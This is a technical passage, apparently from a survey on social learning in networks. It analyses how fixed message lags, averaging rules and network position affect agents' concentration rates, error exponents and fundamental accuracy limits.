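If both links in the two-agent example have a lag of four periods, the mean lag is 2. Each agent has influence 1/2 and gives the other a weight of 1/2, so each link contributes $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot 4=1$. The rate falls from 0.1 to 0.033, a sixth of the 0.2 per period that agent 1 would achieve alone.

The two equations confirm this directly. On average,

$$x_1(t+1)=\tfrac12 x_1(t)+\tfrac12 x_2(t-4)+0.2,\qquad x_2(t+1)=\tfrac12 x_2(t)+\tfrac12 x_1(t-4).$$

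With steady growth, the first equation becomes $3r+\tfrac12(c_1-c_2)=0.2$ and the second becomes $3r=\tfrac12(c_1-c_2)$. Together they give $6r=0.2$, or $r=0.033$, and $c_1-c_2=0.2$. Agent 2 is 0.2 behind agent 1 in log-odds, as it was without a lag. But both agents' log-odds now grow more slowly, so agent 2 takes six periods instead of two to reach agent 1's current level.

When log-odds grow steadily by 0.033 per period, a message that arrives four periods late is $4\times0.033=0.133$ below its sender's current log-odds. The receiver gives the message a weight of one half, so the delay reduces the receiver's log-odds by 0.067 each period. New evidence adds an average of 0.1 per period across the two agents, which leaves 0.033 for growth.

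Learning is even slower at the start. Agent 1's first measurement reaches agent 2 in period 6, and agent 1 first hears a belief that reflects that measurement in period 11. Until then, agent 1's beliefs are the same as if agent 2 could not hear it, and its average log-odds stall just below 0.4. Without a lag, they would be at 1.1 by period 10. Agent 1 needs about 134 periods to reach average log-odds of 4.6, compared with 45 in the group without a lag and 23 if it learns alone.

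### Messages in transit as extra agents

The derivation assumed that all agents' log-odds eventually grow at the same steady rate. A standard technique justifies this assumption by converting a network with lags into a larger network without them.

Tsianos and Rabbat replace a link with a lag of $d$ by a chain of $d$ virtual agents, each holding one message in transit. The first virtual agent copies the sender's belief from the previous period, the second copies the first's, and so on. The receiver then gives the last virtual agent the same weight it gave the original sender.

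In the paper's example, there are three agents, and the link from agent 1 to agent 2 has a lag of two. The chain needs two virtual agents, A and B. Each row of the table shows the weights one listener gives to the previous period's beliefs.

| Listener | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Agent 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
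| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row still sums to one. The weight of 1/6 that agent 2 gave agent 1 has moved to column B. A virtual agent copies one belief, so its row contains a single 1. If the original network was strongly connected, so is the larger one, because each chain leads from one real agent to another.

The virtual agents receive no informative signals, so the larger network is an ordinary network with zero lag in which some agents have zero informativeness. The theorem of Lalitha and colleagues allows such agents. It also allows agents to give no weight to their own beliefs, as virtual agents do. Therefore all log-odds grow at the same rate with probability one, provided that every initial belief, including those in transit at the start, gives every state positive probability. The rate is the average informativeness weighted by influence in the larger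 network.

A virtual agent on the link from $j$ to $i$ has $a_{ij}$ times the influence of agent $i$, since $i$ is the only real agent that receives its message. For all influences to sum to one, each real agent's influence must shrink from $v_i$ to $v_i/(1+D)$, which gives the rate formula. In the two-agent example with a lag of four, each real agent's influence drops from 1/2 to 1/6, and the eight virtual agents, which carry the messages in transit, hold the remaining 2/3.

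Tsianos and Rabbat calculate these influences for networks in which all real agents are equally influential, but to answer a different question. Their agents, like DeGroot's, only average their starting values. Without a lag, the three agents in the table would settle on the plain average of those values. With the lag, each real agent has an influence of 0.3 and each virtual agent has 0.05. If the two messages in transit at the start contain agent 1's starting value, that value gets a weight of 0.4 and the other two get 0.3 each. Tsianos and Rabbat conclude that averaging with delays does not generally produce the average of the starting values.

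In social learning this distortion fades, because it affects only agents' initial beliefs, which new evidence eventually outweighs. The lag does slow learning permanently. For the network in the table, the mean lag is 1/9, and the group learns at nine tenths of the speed it would have without a lag.

Tsianos and Rabbat describe a special case in which only the total lag matters, however it is distributed over the links. In this case, all links run both ways and every agent gives every neighbour the same weight, which is one divided by one plus the largest number of neighbours anyone has. For example, if ten agents form a ring, each gives a weight of 1/3 to itself and to each of the agents on either side. A lag of three on each of the twenty one-way links adds up to 60 and produces a mean lag of two. A lag of 60 on a single link, with no lag on the others, produces the same mean lag and slows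 the group just as much in the long run.

Proofs still use virtual agents. *Delay-Tolerant Augmented-Consensus-based Distributed Directed Optimization* uses an enlarged matrix of this kind for a network whose links have different fixed delays, and notes that the agents themselves never use it.

### How long agents take to fall into step

The rate formula describes a group whose members already learn at the same pace. How soon they reach that pace depends on how quickly averaging removes their disagreements, and lags slow this removal too.

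The usual measure of how fast beliefs converge is the *spectral gap*, one minus the size of the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix. A gap of 0.1 means that, without new evidence, the most persistent disagreement shrinks by about 10% per period. When all agents in the network have equal influence, Tsianos and Rabbat argue, fixed lags of up to $B$ periods reduce the gap by at most a factor that grows like $B^2$.

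The argument derives a lower limit for the gap from the load on the network's busiest link. Every pair of agents is assigned a route, and a link's load depends on the routes that cross it, with long routes and routes between influential agents counting more. Lags make each route at most $B+1$ times as long and add virtual agents as new starting points and destinations, but they create no new routes between real agents. The busiest link therefore stays the same, and the increase in its load can be calculated.

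Tsianos and Rabbat replace the agents with "lazy" ones, who move only halfway to their new value in each period, and assume that laziness never speeds up agreement. This assumption does not hold in general. Two agents who copy each other will swap opinions for ever, but lazy versions of them agree after one period. Lags create a milder version of the same problem because agents' old opinions travel round the network and return to influence them again, and laziness dampens this effect.

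In the two-agent example, the agents agree after one exchange if there is no lag and no new evidence. With a lag of four, the formula of Tsianos and Rabbat gives a gap of at least 0.085 between 1 and the size of the second-largest eigenvalue. That size is actually about 0.96, so the gap is about 0.04, and disagreement can take around 17 periods to halve. For long lags, the time these two agents need to agree grows like the cube of the lag, not the square.

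The paper's simulation also used 15 agents and 50 random sets of delays for each maximum lag. The inverse of the gap grew almost quadratically with the maximum lag. But this was the gap of a lazy, symmetrised version of the network, so the simulation could not have revealed the problem. The paper's broader conclusion, that agreement remains exponentially fast under any fixed lags, is still correct as long as at least one agent gives some weight to its own current value. The rate formula does not depend on the size of the gap.

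### Estimating a number with delayed averages

Biau, Bleakley and Cadre analyse nearly the same equation in *The Statistical Performance of Collaborative Inference*. Their agents want to estimate the unknown mean $m$ of a random quantity, and each agent makes one independent observation of it per period. Agent $i$ keeps a running total $Z_i$, which it updates by

$$Z_i(t+1)=\sum_j a_{ij}\,Z_j(t-B_{ij})+X_i(t+1),$$

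where $X_i(t+1)$ is the new observation and $B_{ij}$ is the fixed delay. The agent's estimate is its total divided by the number of periods. This is the geometric rule with observations in place of the log-odds added by signals, although an agent's own total may also be delayed here.

Biau and colleagues trace an agent's total back through time. The total consists of the agent's latest observation and a weighted mixture of older totals, which break down in the same way. Each step back along any route through the network therefore adds one observation, and a step over a link with delay $B_{ij}$ goes back $1+B_{ij}$ periods.

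Counting steps also explains the rate formula. An average step goes back $1+D$ periods, so an average route fits about $t/(1+D)$ steps into $t$ periods and picks up that many observations. Delays make each step longer, so each agent's total contains fewer observations.

This biases estimation. The agents divide by $t$, but their totals contain only $t/(1+D)$ observations' worth of evidence, so their estimates settle at $m/(1+D)$. With a lag of four in the two-agent network, both agents would estimate a third of the true mean, however long they continued. Scutari and colleagues also find that delays generally bias the final result, and they propose a second round of calculation to remove the bias. In social learning, dividing all log-odds by three doesn't change their signs, so the agents still favour the right state but become certain of it more slowly.

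Biau and colleagues try to correct the estimate by multiplying it by $t/\kappa(t)$, where $\kappa(t)$ is the number of steps after which every possible route has gone back almost to the start. They state that the corrected estimate approaches the true mean and that its expected squared error falls in proportion to $1/t$. They prove this only for agents in a line who assign only weights of one half, the smallest case being a pair with equal weights.

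The correction works if all delays are equal, including the delay on an agent's own total. With a common delay of $B$, every step goes back $B+1$ periods, so $\kappa(t)$ is about $t/(B+1)$ and the correction factor is about $B+1$, which is the correct value.

The correction fails when agents use their own totals without delay. A route that stays with the same agent throughout then meets no delays and takes nearly $t$ steps to get back to the start, so $\kappa(t)$ is nearly $t$ and the correction factor approaches one. In the two-agent network with a lag of four, the "corrected" estimate would still settle at $m/3$. The proof wrongly counts $\kappa(t)$ observations along every route, although routes with delays reach the start after far fewer. The right factor in this case is $1+D$.

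Another part of their proof, unaffected by the lag, shows that the variance of an agent's total grows at most in proportion to time. The standard deviation therefore grows no faster than the square root of time, so noise becomes negligible relative to a total that grows steadily.

### Arithmetic averaging with a lag

With a fixed lag, the arithmetic rule becomes

$$\mu_{i,t+1}(\theta)=a_{ii}\,\mu_{i,t}(\theta)\,\frac{\ell_i(s_{i,t+1}\mid\theta)}{m_{i,t}(s_{i,t+1})}+\sum_{j\neq i}a_{ij}\,\mu_{j,t-d_{ij}}(\theta).$$

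Virtual agents are harder to use here because the theorem of Jadbabaie and colleagues requires every agent to give some weight to its own updated belief, and virtual agents give theirs none. A more promising approach is to return to their proof, which relies on the fact that the group's influence-weighted belief in the truth never falls in expectation.

With a lag, the group's average belief in the truth can fall even when no evidence against the truth has arrived. In the earlier case, agent 1's first measurement moves it from 1/2 to 7/12 while agent 2 stays at 1/2, so the average rises from 0.5 to about 0.542. Now suppose the lag is four and the next measurement is neutral. Agent 1 averages its 7/12 with an old message of 1/2 and falls back to 13/24. Agent 2 stays at 1/2 because the message carrying agent 1's new belief has not reached it yet, and the average drops to about 0.521.

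The remedy is to count the beliefs in transit as well:

$$M_t=\sum_i v_i\,\mu_{i,t}(\theta^*)+\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}v_i\,a_{ij}\sum_{s=1}^{d_{ij}}\mu_{j,t-s}(\theta^*).$$

The second term contains every message that agent $j$ has sent but agent $i$ has not yet used, multiplied by the weight $i$ will give it. Averaging now only moves belief from one part of the total to another. In the example, the first measurement raises $M_t$ by 1/24, and the neutral one leaves it unchanged.

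*On the duality between consensus problems and Markov processes* (Atay, 2016) uses the same kind of total for agents who average in continuous time and receive no new evidence. Their influence-weighted opinion stays constant without delays, but with delays the total stays constant only if it includes the opinions in transit.

Only new signals can change $M_t$. Given everything that has happened up to period $t$, its expected change is

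$$\sum_i v_i\,a_{ii}\,\mu_{i,t}(\theta^*)\sum_s\frac{\big(\ell_i(s\mid\theta^*)-m_{i,t}(s)\big)^2}{m_{i,t}(s)},$$

which is never negative. The total cannot exceed $1+D$, because all beliefs are at most one and the weights add up to $1+D$. By the martingale convergence theorem it must settle down, and the expected changes must go to zero. Each agent therefore ends up either predicting its next signal with the right probabilities or giving up its belief in the truth.

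To turn this into a proof that everyone learns, one has to fill in three more steps. All three seem to carry over from the case without a lag:

- *Beliefs in the truth must not go to zero.* The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. If $M_t$ contains the logarithms of the beliefs instead of the beliefs themselves, it therefore also never falls in expectation. It cannot rise above zero, so it settles at a finite value, which it could not do if any agent's belief in the truth went to zero. This works once every belief in the total is positive.
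- *Forecasts of longer sequences must become correct.* An agent's next belief contains its own updated belief and its neighbours' messages, and only the first depends on its new signal. Its next forecast has to be right whichever signal it receives, which forces its forecasts of two signals in a row to be right, then of three, and so on. Old messages fit this argument as well as recent ones, since neither depends on the new signal.
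- *Agents must rule out the states that only others can detect.* The earlier argument still applies, except that the lower limit on agent $i$'s belief in a false state now depends on what agent $j$ believed $1+d_{ij}$ periods earlier instead of one.

Nobody appears to have published these steps for arithmetic averaging with a lag. Oukaci and colleagues prove learning for arithmetic averaging and for rules that differ between agents and change over time, but they assume that messages arrive without delay. It is reasonable to expect that arithmetic averaging still leads to learning under any fixed lag, but this is not an established theorem.

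The argument does not show how fast belief in a false state falls, but we can set upper limits on the rate. Belief cannot fall faster than under the geometric rule with the same timing, because an arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean. Under the timing used by Jadbabaie and colleagues, the rate in the two-agent example is at most 0.05 even without a lag. A mean lag of two divides this limit by three, to about 0.017.

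Better signals can speed up learning only to a limit, and a lag lowers that limit. Suppose agent 1's signals reveal the state, so that it updates its own belief in the false state to zero. It must then average this zero with what agent 2 believed earlier, and agent 2 gives half its weight to its own old belief. Without a lag, the belief in the false state falls by about 19% per period. With a lag of four periods, it falls by only about 6%, and no improvement in agent 1's signals can make it fall faster. Under the geometric rule, agent 1's zero would instead rule out the false state for agent 2 as soon as the first message arrived.

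## Becoming sure and becoming right: two measures of speed

Delay slows the growth of agents' confidence, but less confident agents are not necessarily wrong more often. An agent with log-odds of 2 and an agent with log-odds of 6 both favour the true state, and if they had to pick a state they would pick the same one. All the speeds given so far have been *concentration rates*, the log-odds an agent gains per period. The *error exponent* measures how fast agents stop picking the wrong state. If $p_i(t)$ is the probability that agent $i$ finds some false state at least as likely as the true one in period $t$, its error exponent is

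$$E=\lim_{t\to\infty}-\frac1t\log p_i(t).$$

An exponent of 0.05 means that the probability of error eventually falls by about 5% per period.

Under geometric averaging, a fixed lag lowers the concentration rate but does not change the error exponent. The lag still makes agents err more often, but only by a factor that converges to a constant. Part of this factor comes from averaging, and the rest would remain under any rule because information takes time to travel between agents.

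### How confidence and accuracy come apart

An agent can raise its concentration rate without learning anything by multiplying all its log-odds by ten. Scala, Carpentiero and colleagues conclude in *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning* (2026) that the concentration rate is not a valid measure of how well a group decides. In their example, agents record only whether each Gaussian measurement lies above some threshold, which discards part of the evidence. If the agents multiply their log-odds by a large enough constant, their concentration rate exceeds that of a central observer who sees every measurement in full. But they still pick the same states as before, and they err more often than the observer.

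Multiplying the log-odds raises the concentration rate without reducing errors, because errors depend on how large the fluctuations are relative to the average, and multiplication enlarges both equally. A higher concentration rate does mean that belief in the truth eventually ends up higher, but the time this takes varies from one run to the next. In two simulated runs by Scala and colleagues, it took about 25 periods in one and about 130 in the other. Until then, the multiplied log-odds swung so widely that the agent was sometimes almost sure of the false state.

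For Gaussian measurements with the same variance in both states, the error exponent has a simple formula. A signal with informativeness $h_j$ adds log-odds with mean $h_j$ and variance $2h_j$. In the long run, agent $j$'s signals enter everyone's log-odds with a weight equal to $j$'s influence $v_j$, so after $t$ periods the log-odds have a mean of about $t\sum_j v_jh_j$ and a variance of about $2t\sum_j v_j^2h_j$. The probability that a normal variable lies below zero falls roughly like $\exp(-\text{mean}^2/2\,\text{variance})$, which gives

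$$E=\frac{\big(\sum_j v_j h_j\big)^2}{4\sum_j v_j^2 h_j}.$$

If ten agents have equal influence and the same informativeness $h$, their concentration rate is $h$, a tenth of a central observer's. But their error exponent is $10h/4$, the same as the observer's, because averaging divides both the evidence and its fluctuations by ten. Huang and Wang (2024) prove in *On the Price of Decentralization in Decentralized Detection* that, with two states and independent signals, geometric averaging matches the central observer's exponent whenever all agents have equal influence. When influence is unequal, the exponent is usually lower than the observer's. For example, two equally informed agents with influences of 0.8 and 0.2 still have a concentration rate of $h$, but their exponent is $0.37h$ instead of the observer's $0.5h$.

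The gap can be much larger. İnan, Kayaalp and colleagues (2022), in *Social Learning under Randomized Collaborations*, study agents who each listen to one neighbour per period, chosen at random with probabilities equal to the trust weights. They prove that the concentration rate is the same as if every agent listened to all its neighbours. In a special case, agents drop their own belief and adopt the chosen neighbour's, so an agent's log-odds contain only one signal from each period. Ten equally informed agents who do this still have a concentration rate of $h$, but with Gaussian signals their error exponent is $h/4$, no better than that of one agent working alone.

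In the two-agent example, the exchange halves agent 1's concentration rate but hardly affects its accuracy. Agent 1's error exponent is 0.05 both alone and in the group. Agent 2's is also 0.05, since both agents rely on the same measurements.

The concentration rate still matters to an agent that acts only once it is 99% sure, because a lower rate makes it wait longer. But the rate is a poor guide for ranking rules. Earlier work preferred a rule based on the lowest belief among neighbours to geometric averaging because that rule has a higher concentration rate. In simulations with three states, Scala and colleagues find that it makes more errors than geometric averaging. Arithmetic averaging also does considerably worse than geometric averaging, and its errors fall at a slower exponential rate.

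### Why a fixed lag leaves the error exponent alone

To see how a lag affects errors, write an agent's log-odds as a sum over every signal that anyone in the group has received. If all agents start at even odds,

$$x_i(t)=\sum_j\sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} w_{ij}(\tau)\,y_j(t-\tau),$$

where $w_{ij}(\tau)$ is the weight that agent $i$'s log-odds give to the signal agent $j$ received $\tau$ periods ago. Without a lag, this weight approaches $v_j$ as the signal gets older. With a lag, it approaches $v_j/(1+D)$, where $D$ is the mean lag. This follows from treating messages in transit as extra agents, which shrinks every real agent's influence by the same factor.

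In the long run, the lag divides all the evidence by $1+D$, regardless of which agent received it, so the factor $(1+D)^2$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula for $E$ and cancels. Recent signals have not yet reached their long-run weights, but the number still far from them does not grow with time, so these signals cannot change the exponent. With a lag of four in the two-agent example, the concentration rate falls from 0.1 to 0.033 while the error exponent stays at 0.05.

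This conclusion follows from the derivation of the rate formula, but no published theorem appears to state it. The conclusion requires geometric averaging, fixed lags and at least one agent that gives weight to its own current belief. Extreme signals must also be rare, as they are with Gaussian measurements, or one misleading recent signal could outweigh a long history. The argument does not cover arithmetic averaging, in which a signal's weight depends on agents' current beliefs.

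*Inaccuracy rates for distributed inference over random networks* (Bajović, 2022) shows that random link failures can lower the error exponent even if they leave the concentration rate unchanged. Suppose the connection between the two agents fails in both directions with probability 0.96 in each period, and that each agent keeps its own belief when it does. Both still gain 0.1 per period in the long run. But with probability $0.96^t$ the connection fails in all of the first $t$ periods, leaving agent 2 at even odds. Agent 2's error exponent is therefore at most $-\log 0.96$, or about 0.041, instead of 0.05. A fixed lag cannot keep agent 2 uninformed for so long, because every message arrives on schedule.

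Bajović also simulates three agents in a chain that estimate a quantity. One link works 80% of the time and the other 20%. The probability of a large estimation error falls fastest for the middle agent and slowest for the end agent with the less reliable link. When both links always work, the probability falls equally fast for all three agents, and faster than for any of them when links can fail.

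### The price of uneven weights

Two agents with the same error exponent can still differ in accuracy. If one errs with probability $e^{-t}$ and the other with probability $100e^{-t}$, both have an exponent of 1, but the second remains a hundred times as likely to err. Huang and Wang proved that for geometric averaging, corrected for unequal influence, this factor has an upper limit that does not grow with time. Scala and colleagues found its exact value for Gaussian signals.

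The factor arises because agents do not weight all the evidence equally. Suppose all the evidence comes from one agent, and let $w(\tau)$ be the weight of a measurement that is $\tau$ periods old and $w(\infty)$ the weight it eventually settles at. In the long run, the listener is as accurate as someone who weights all measurements equally but has

$$N=\sum_{\tau}\left(\frac{w(\tau)}{w(\infty)}-1\right)^2$$

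fewer of them. Each missing Gaussian measurement multiplies the probability of error by $e^{h/4}$. If several agents have informative signals, the formula of Scala and colleagues computes $N_j$ for each agent $j$ and gives a total factor of $\exp\big(\tfrac14\sum_j h_jN_j\big)$.

Without a lag, agent 1 in the two-agent example gives its latest measurement a weight of 1 and all older ones a weight of 1/2, so $N=1$. Agent 2 has not yet heard of the latest measurement and gives the older ones a weight of 1/2, so again $N=1$.

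A lag of four makes the weights much more uneven. They eventually settle at 1/6, but agent 1's latest measurement still enters with a weight of 1, six times that level, which alone adds 25 to $N$. The weight then falls to 0.002 for a measurement nine periods old and jumps to 0.25 for one ten periods old, because by then the measurement has come back from agent 2. The swings gradually die out. In total, $N$ is about 44 for agent 1 and 24 for agent 2, so agent 1 eventually errs about 9 times as often, and agent 2 about 3 times as often, as someone who weights all measurements equally.

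Agent 1, which makes the measurements, becomes less accurate than the agent that hears about them late. Most of agent 1's loss of accuracy comes from giving its newest measurement full weight. If agents averaged after updating, as they do in the model of Scala and colleagues, agent 1's $N$ would be about 19.

The factor takes time to build up. After 100 periods, agent 1 favours the false state with a probability of about 0.4% with the lag, compared with 0.08% if it works alone. Even with the lag, it is more accurate than its beliefs suggest. After 134 periods, its average log-odds reach 4.6 and it is typically about 99% sure, but its probability of error is below 0.1%.

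A lag also gives starting beliefs more weight relative to the evidence. Suppose one of two states is true 65% of the time, and all agents start with beliefs that reflect this. Averaging among ten equally influential agents divides the evidence by ten but not the starting belief, so each agent in effect counts its starting belief ten times. According to Scala and colleagues, this makes errors about eight times as frequent in the long run.

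A mean lag of $D$ multiplies this overcounting by $1+D$. In the two-agent example, the starting belief counts twice without a lag. With a lag of four, it counts six times if the messages in transit at the start also contain it. Scala and colleagues' formula then gives 5% more errors without the lag and about 2.5 times as many with it, in addition to the losses from uneven weights.

### What no rule can avoid

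The losses described so far come from a particular rule. In *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making*, Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate an agent could be with unlimited memory and messages and the best possible rule. Their model has no lag, but information still takes time to cross the network.

In their model, agents exchange information in the same period in which they receive their signals, so an agent learns of its immediate neighbours' signals without delay. The paper therefore counts the distance to a neighbour as zero, and every further step adds one. If $n_{kj}$ is the distance from agent $j$ to agent $k$, then in period $t$ agent $k$ can hold agent $j$'s signals only up to period $t-n_{kj}$. It can do no better than apply Bayes' rule to all the signals that could have reached it. From even odds, its log-odds are then

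$$\sum_j\;\sum_{s=1}^{t-n_{kj}} y_j(s).$$

A central observer would have every signal up to period $t$. Agent $k$ therefore always lacks the latest $n_{kj}$ signals from each agent $j$.

A standard inequality, the Chernoff bound, shows what the missing signals cost. For any $u$ between 0 and 1, the probability that a sum $S$ is zero or negative is at most the average value of $e^{-uS}$. When the signals are independent, this average is a product with one factor for each signal. A signal from agent $j$ contributes the factor $e^{-g_j}$, where

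$$g_j=-\log\sum_s \ell_j(s\mid\theta^*)^{1-u}\,\ell_j(s\mid\theta)^{u}$$

(for continuous measurements the sum becomes an integral). The best bound uses the $u$ that makes the total $\sum_j g_j$ as large as possible, and this total is the central observer's error exponent $E$. Agent $k$'s product lacks $n_{kj}$ factors for each agent $j$, which makes its bound larger by

$$L_k=\exp\Big(\sum_j n_{kj}\,g_j\Big).$$

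Comparing upper bounds does not prove that the probabilities themselves differ by this much, so Carpentiero and colleagues calculate them more precisely. The central observer's probability of error behaves like a constant times $e^{-Et}/\sqrt t$, and the ratio of agent $k$'s probability of error to the central observer's converges to $L_k$. No other rule can make this limit smaller. Agents can attain it, for instance by passing on labelled copies of all signals.

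The theorem assumes independent signals with continuous distributions and few extreme values, so it covers Gaussian measurements but not coin tosses. With more than two states, the pair hardest to tell apart determines the loss. If several pairs tie for hardest, the loss is a weighted average over them.

The loss also amounts to a permanent delay. Since the observer's probability of error falls by a factor of $e^{E}$ per period, agent $k$ reaches any given accuracy later than the observer by

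$$T_k=\frac{\log L_k}{E}=\frac{\sum_j g_j\,n_{kj}}{\sum_j g_j}$$

periods, if the same loss applies to all the hardest pairs of states. This is an average distance in which better-informed agents count more. For Gaussian measurements, $g_j=h_j/4$, so the weights are proportional to informativeness. A distant agent with useless signals causes no delay.

Agent $k$ cannot catch up by waiting, because the observer keeps collecting evidence too. When they choose between states, agent $k$'s probability of error falls exponentially but stays larger than the observer's by the same factor, however long they continue. This factor matters most while errors are still fairly likely, because later both probabilities are so small that the difference between them hardly matters. Estimating a number is different, because the squared error of an average of $t$ measurements falls like $1/t$, so someone who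 lacks the latest ten measurements is eventually almost as accurate as someone who has them.

### Rings and random graphs

In a ring of 25 agents, where each hears only the one before it, an agent is at distance zero from itself and from its one neighbour. The others are at distances 1, 2, and so on up to 23. If all agents are equally informed, the delay is the average distance:

$$T_k=\frac{1+2+\dots+23}{25}=\frac{24\times 23}{50}\approx 11\text{ periods}.$$

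(The simplified formula in the paper drops a factor of one half and would give 22.) Each signal in the paper's example has an informativeness of 0.05. The loss is therefore $\exp(276\times0.05/4)$, or about 31, so even with the best possible rule each agent errs about 31 times as often as the central observer. Carpentiero and colleagues put the gap in their plot at about two orders of magnitude, but their formula gives one and a half.

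The delay grows in proportion to the size of a ring. It grows much more slowly in random graphs, in which any two agents are connected with the same probability. The paper sets this probability just high enough that large graphs are almost always connected, and uses a known approximation for the typical distance in such a graph of $K$ agents:

$$T_k\approx\frac{\log K-0.577}{\log m}-\frac12,$$

where $m$ is the average number of neighbours, here 1.1 times $\log K$. The delay grows roughly like the logarithm of the number of agents, and a little more slowly because the number of neighbours also rises. Simulated graphs follow the formula well. For 50 agents, it gives a delay of about 1.8 periods, compared with 23.5 in a ring of the same size.

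### Why averaging does worse

Carpentiero and colleagues also prove that geometric averaging generally does not reach this limit. They consider equally informed agents with Gaussian signals and equal influence, for whom the sum of squared deviations gives the exact loss. Agent $k$, at distance $n_{kj}$ from agent $j$, cannot yet have received $j$'s latest $n_{kj}$ signals, so each of these has a weight of zero and adds 1 to the sum. These terms make up the unavoidable loss. Every other signal adds to the loss unless its weight equals the long-run value, and weights generally reach that value only in the limit. Geometric averaging therefore has a strictly larger loss than the best rule, except in special cases such as a network in which everyone hears everyone and weights them equally.

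The extra loss comes from overwriting beliefs. When an agent hears the same signal several times through its neighbours' beliefs, it cannot separate the copies or correct the signal's weight. If it received labelled signals instead, it could count each one once.

In a ring, the extra loss is large. If each agent gives half its weight to itself and half to the agent it hears, the squared deviations add up to a delay of $(K-1)(K-2)/3$ periods for $K$ agents. For 25 agents this is 184 periods, compared with the unavoidable 11. A signal spreads out slowly as it travels round the ring, and the time until all agents give it nearly equal weight grows with the square of the number of agents.

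| Agents | Ring, best rule | Ring, geometric averaging | Random graph, best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11 | 184 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 49 | 3,234 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 499 | 332,334 | 2.6 |

The table gives long-run delays, measured in periods behind the central observer. In the largest ring, the delay from averaging takes a very long time to reach its full length.

Better-connected networks lose much less accuracy. For a network of ten agents with weak signals, Scala and colleagues calculated that a central agent eventually errs 4% more often than the central observer, and a peripheral agent 47% more often. They then removed one link and made several others one-way, while correcting for unequal influence. The central agent's figure rose to 12%, but the peripheral agent's fell to 36%. Different trust weights on the same links raised the figures to 29% for the central agent and 155% for the peripheral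 one. Having fewer links therefore does not always make an agent less accurate, and the weights can matter as much as the links.

### Slow links

The proof of the limit uses only the number of recent signals that each agent lacks, so it also applies when signals are missing because links are slow, provided distance is measured in time. A link with a lag of $d$ takes $1+d$ periods to cross, and the distance from agent $j$ to agent $k$ is the travel time along the fastest route, minus one for the exchange within the same period. With a lag of two on every link, the average distance in the ring of 25 rises from 11 periods to 35, and the unavoidable loss rises from a factor of 31 to a factor of about 57,000.

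The fastest route need not have the fewest links. If a direct link has a lag of five but a detour through a third agent has none, the best rule uses the detour, and the slow link does no harm. Under geometric averaging, an agent that gives weight to the slow link keeps mixing in the old beliefs that arrive over it, even if newer information reaches the agent by the detour.

The two-agent example shows how much of the damage is avoidable. The standard timing already uses last period's beliefs, so agent 2 lacks the latest measurement even without a lag, and the latest five with a lag of four. Agent 1 makes all the measurements itself, so it never lacks any. The last two columns show how many periods each agent ends up behind someone who weights every measurement equally.

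| | Concentration rate | Error exponent | Delay, best rule | Delay, geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1, no lag | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 2, no lag | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 1, lag of four | 0.033 | 0.05 | 0 | 44 |
| Agent 2, lag of four | 0.033 | 0.05 | 5 | 24 |

Agent 1 could avoid its entire loss by ignoring agent 2, which has no evidence of its own. Agent 2 cannot avoid a delay of five periods, which makes its errors about 28% more frequent. Averaging old beliefs makes its errors more than three times as frequent.

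## Who holds the information and where they sit

In the two-agent example, agent 1 learns more slowly because it listens to a neighbour who has no evidence. In a larger group, most agents have some evidence, but some have much more than others. The speed of learning depends on how influential the well-informed agents are, and on whether any one of them has information the group needs.

### The best informed at the centre

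Under geometric averaging without a lag, everyone's log-odds grow by $\sum_j v_j h_j(\theta)$ per period. Molavi, Ali Jadbabaie and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi ask where in a given network the agents with the best signals should sit when agents use arithmetic averaging with its original timing. For that rule, the rate is at most the same sum multiplied by the weight agents give their own updated beliefs, and it is close to this limit when single signals reveal little.

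Take three agents in a star. The agent at the centre gives itself a weight of 1/2 and each outer agent 1/4, while each outer agent splits its weight evenly between itself and the centre. The centre then has influence 1/2 and the outer agents 1/4 each. Suppose the three agents' signals have an informativeness of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 against every false state. If one of the two better-informed agents is at the centre, the rate is

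$$\tfrac12\cdot0.4+\tfrac14\cdot0.4+\tfrac14\cdot0.2=0.35.$$

With the least informed agent at the centre, it is 0.30.

Molavi shows that giving the best signals to the most influential agents is also at least as good as any other arrangement in any strongly connected network where, of any two agents, one is at least as well informed as the other against every false state. The group puts more weight on what influential agents observe, so good signals have more effect when these agents receive them.

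Influence can also make up for poor signals, since an agent's contribution is its influence multiplied by the informativeness of its signals. An agent with a quarter of another's influence needs signals four times as informative to contribute as much. *Naive Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (2018) describes a similar trade-off in a model that extends DeGroot's to differently informed agents. In effect, the model counts each agent's signal a number of times equal to the agent's influence, and a more informative signal adds more each time.

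Molavi cites a field study of a microfinance programme in 43 villages in southern India, where more people eventually joined if the first villagers to hear of it were more central in the social network. The study supports the result only loosely, because joining a programme is not the same as learning which state is true.

Uneven influence helps a group with few informed members learn much faster if those members are the influential ones. If only one of 1,000 agents has any evidence, its influence is 1/2 at the centre of a star but 1/1,000 in a ring where all agents have equal influence, so the group learns 500 times as fast in the star.

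### The best informed at the edge

The advice reverses when every agent has information that nobody else can get. In Molavi's example, each agent can recognise one state but cannot tell the others apart. Suppose the three agents in the star are such experts, again with informativeness 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the true state is a fourth one that none of them can recognise. Only one agent's signals count against each false state, so the group rules that state out at a rate equal to that agent's influence times its informativeness.

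With one of the better experts at the centre, the three rates are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The slowest rate determines when the group is sure of the truth. With the weakest expert at the centre, all three rates are 0.1, and the group becomes sure twice as fast.

A false state can be slow to eliminate because the only expert on it has weak signals or because others pay that expert little attention. If the best experts are also the most influential, both problems affect the same state. If the best experts sit at the edge of the network instead, the problems affect different states. In Molavi's example, this arrangement is the best possible. For experts whose knowledge overlaps, Molavi proves only that no other arrangement can be faster by more than a certain amount, which shrinks as each expert's lead in their own subject grows.

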